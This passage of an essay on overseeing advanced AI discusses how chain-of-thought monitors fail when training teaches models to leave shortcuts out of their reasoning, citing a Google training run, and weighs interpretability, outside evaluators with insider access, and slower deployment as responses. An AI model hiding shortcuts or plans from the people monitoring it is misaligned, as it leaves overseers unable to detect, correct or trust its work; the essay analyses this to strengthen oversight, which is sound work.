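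The bigger weakness is that the monitor may depend on the same evidence as a person. If training has taught a model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, the monitor won't find them there, however fast it reads. Baker and colleagues named the risk of promoting obfuscation in their paper's title, and Google's training run is an example. Monitors should therefore also examine actions and finished work, where the signs of shortcuts at Google were still visible.

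Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, might avoid this weakness by looking at activations directly. In principle, it could reveal a plan that appears in neither the reasoning nor the log. It is the most attractive reply to Aguirre, but there is the least evidence that it can oversee AI in use. OpenAI announced in November that Goodfire, an interpretability company, would be one of four organisations assessing its work from within. That suggests OpenAI expects to learn something from interpretability, but doesn't show that anyone could use it to catch a misbehaving system in time to stop it.

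Outsiders can check whether a company's own overseers are doing their jobs. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of the AI evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors, which include Apollo Research and Transluce. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

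These arrangements are too new to have much of a record. They give outsiders a better view of the AI and of the company, which is valuable when the company has commercial reasons to overlook a problem. But if METR found something alarming, it could only publish a report, and somebody with more power over Anthropic would have to stop the AI.

Slower deployment addresses the speed problem more directly because it gives people time to use what they have learned. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's alignment standards. This is good evidence that a company can still stop when it senses a problem, although OpenAI was judging its own model and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

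Holding back a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. How much this would help depends on what people do with the time. They could rerun the model's work against tests it has never seen, or practise shutting it down halfway through long tasks. Reading its reasoning for longer wouldn't reveal much if training had already taught it what to leave out.
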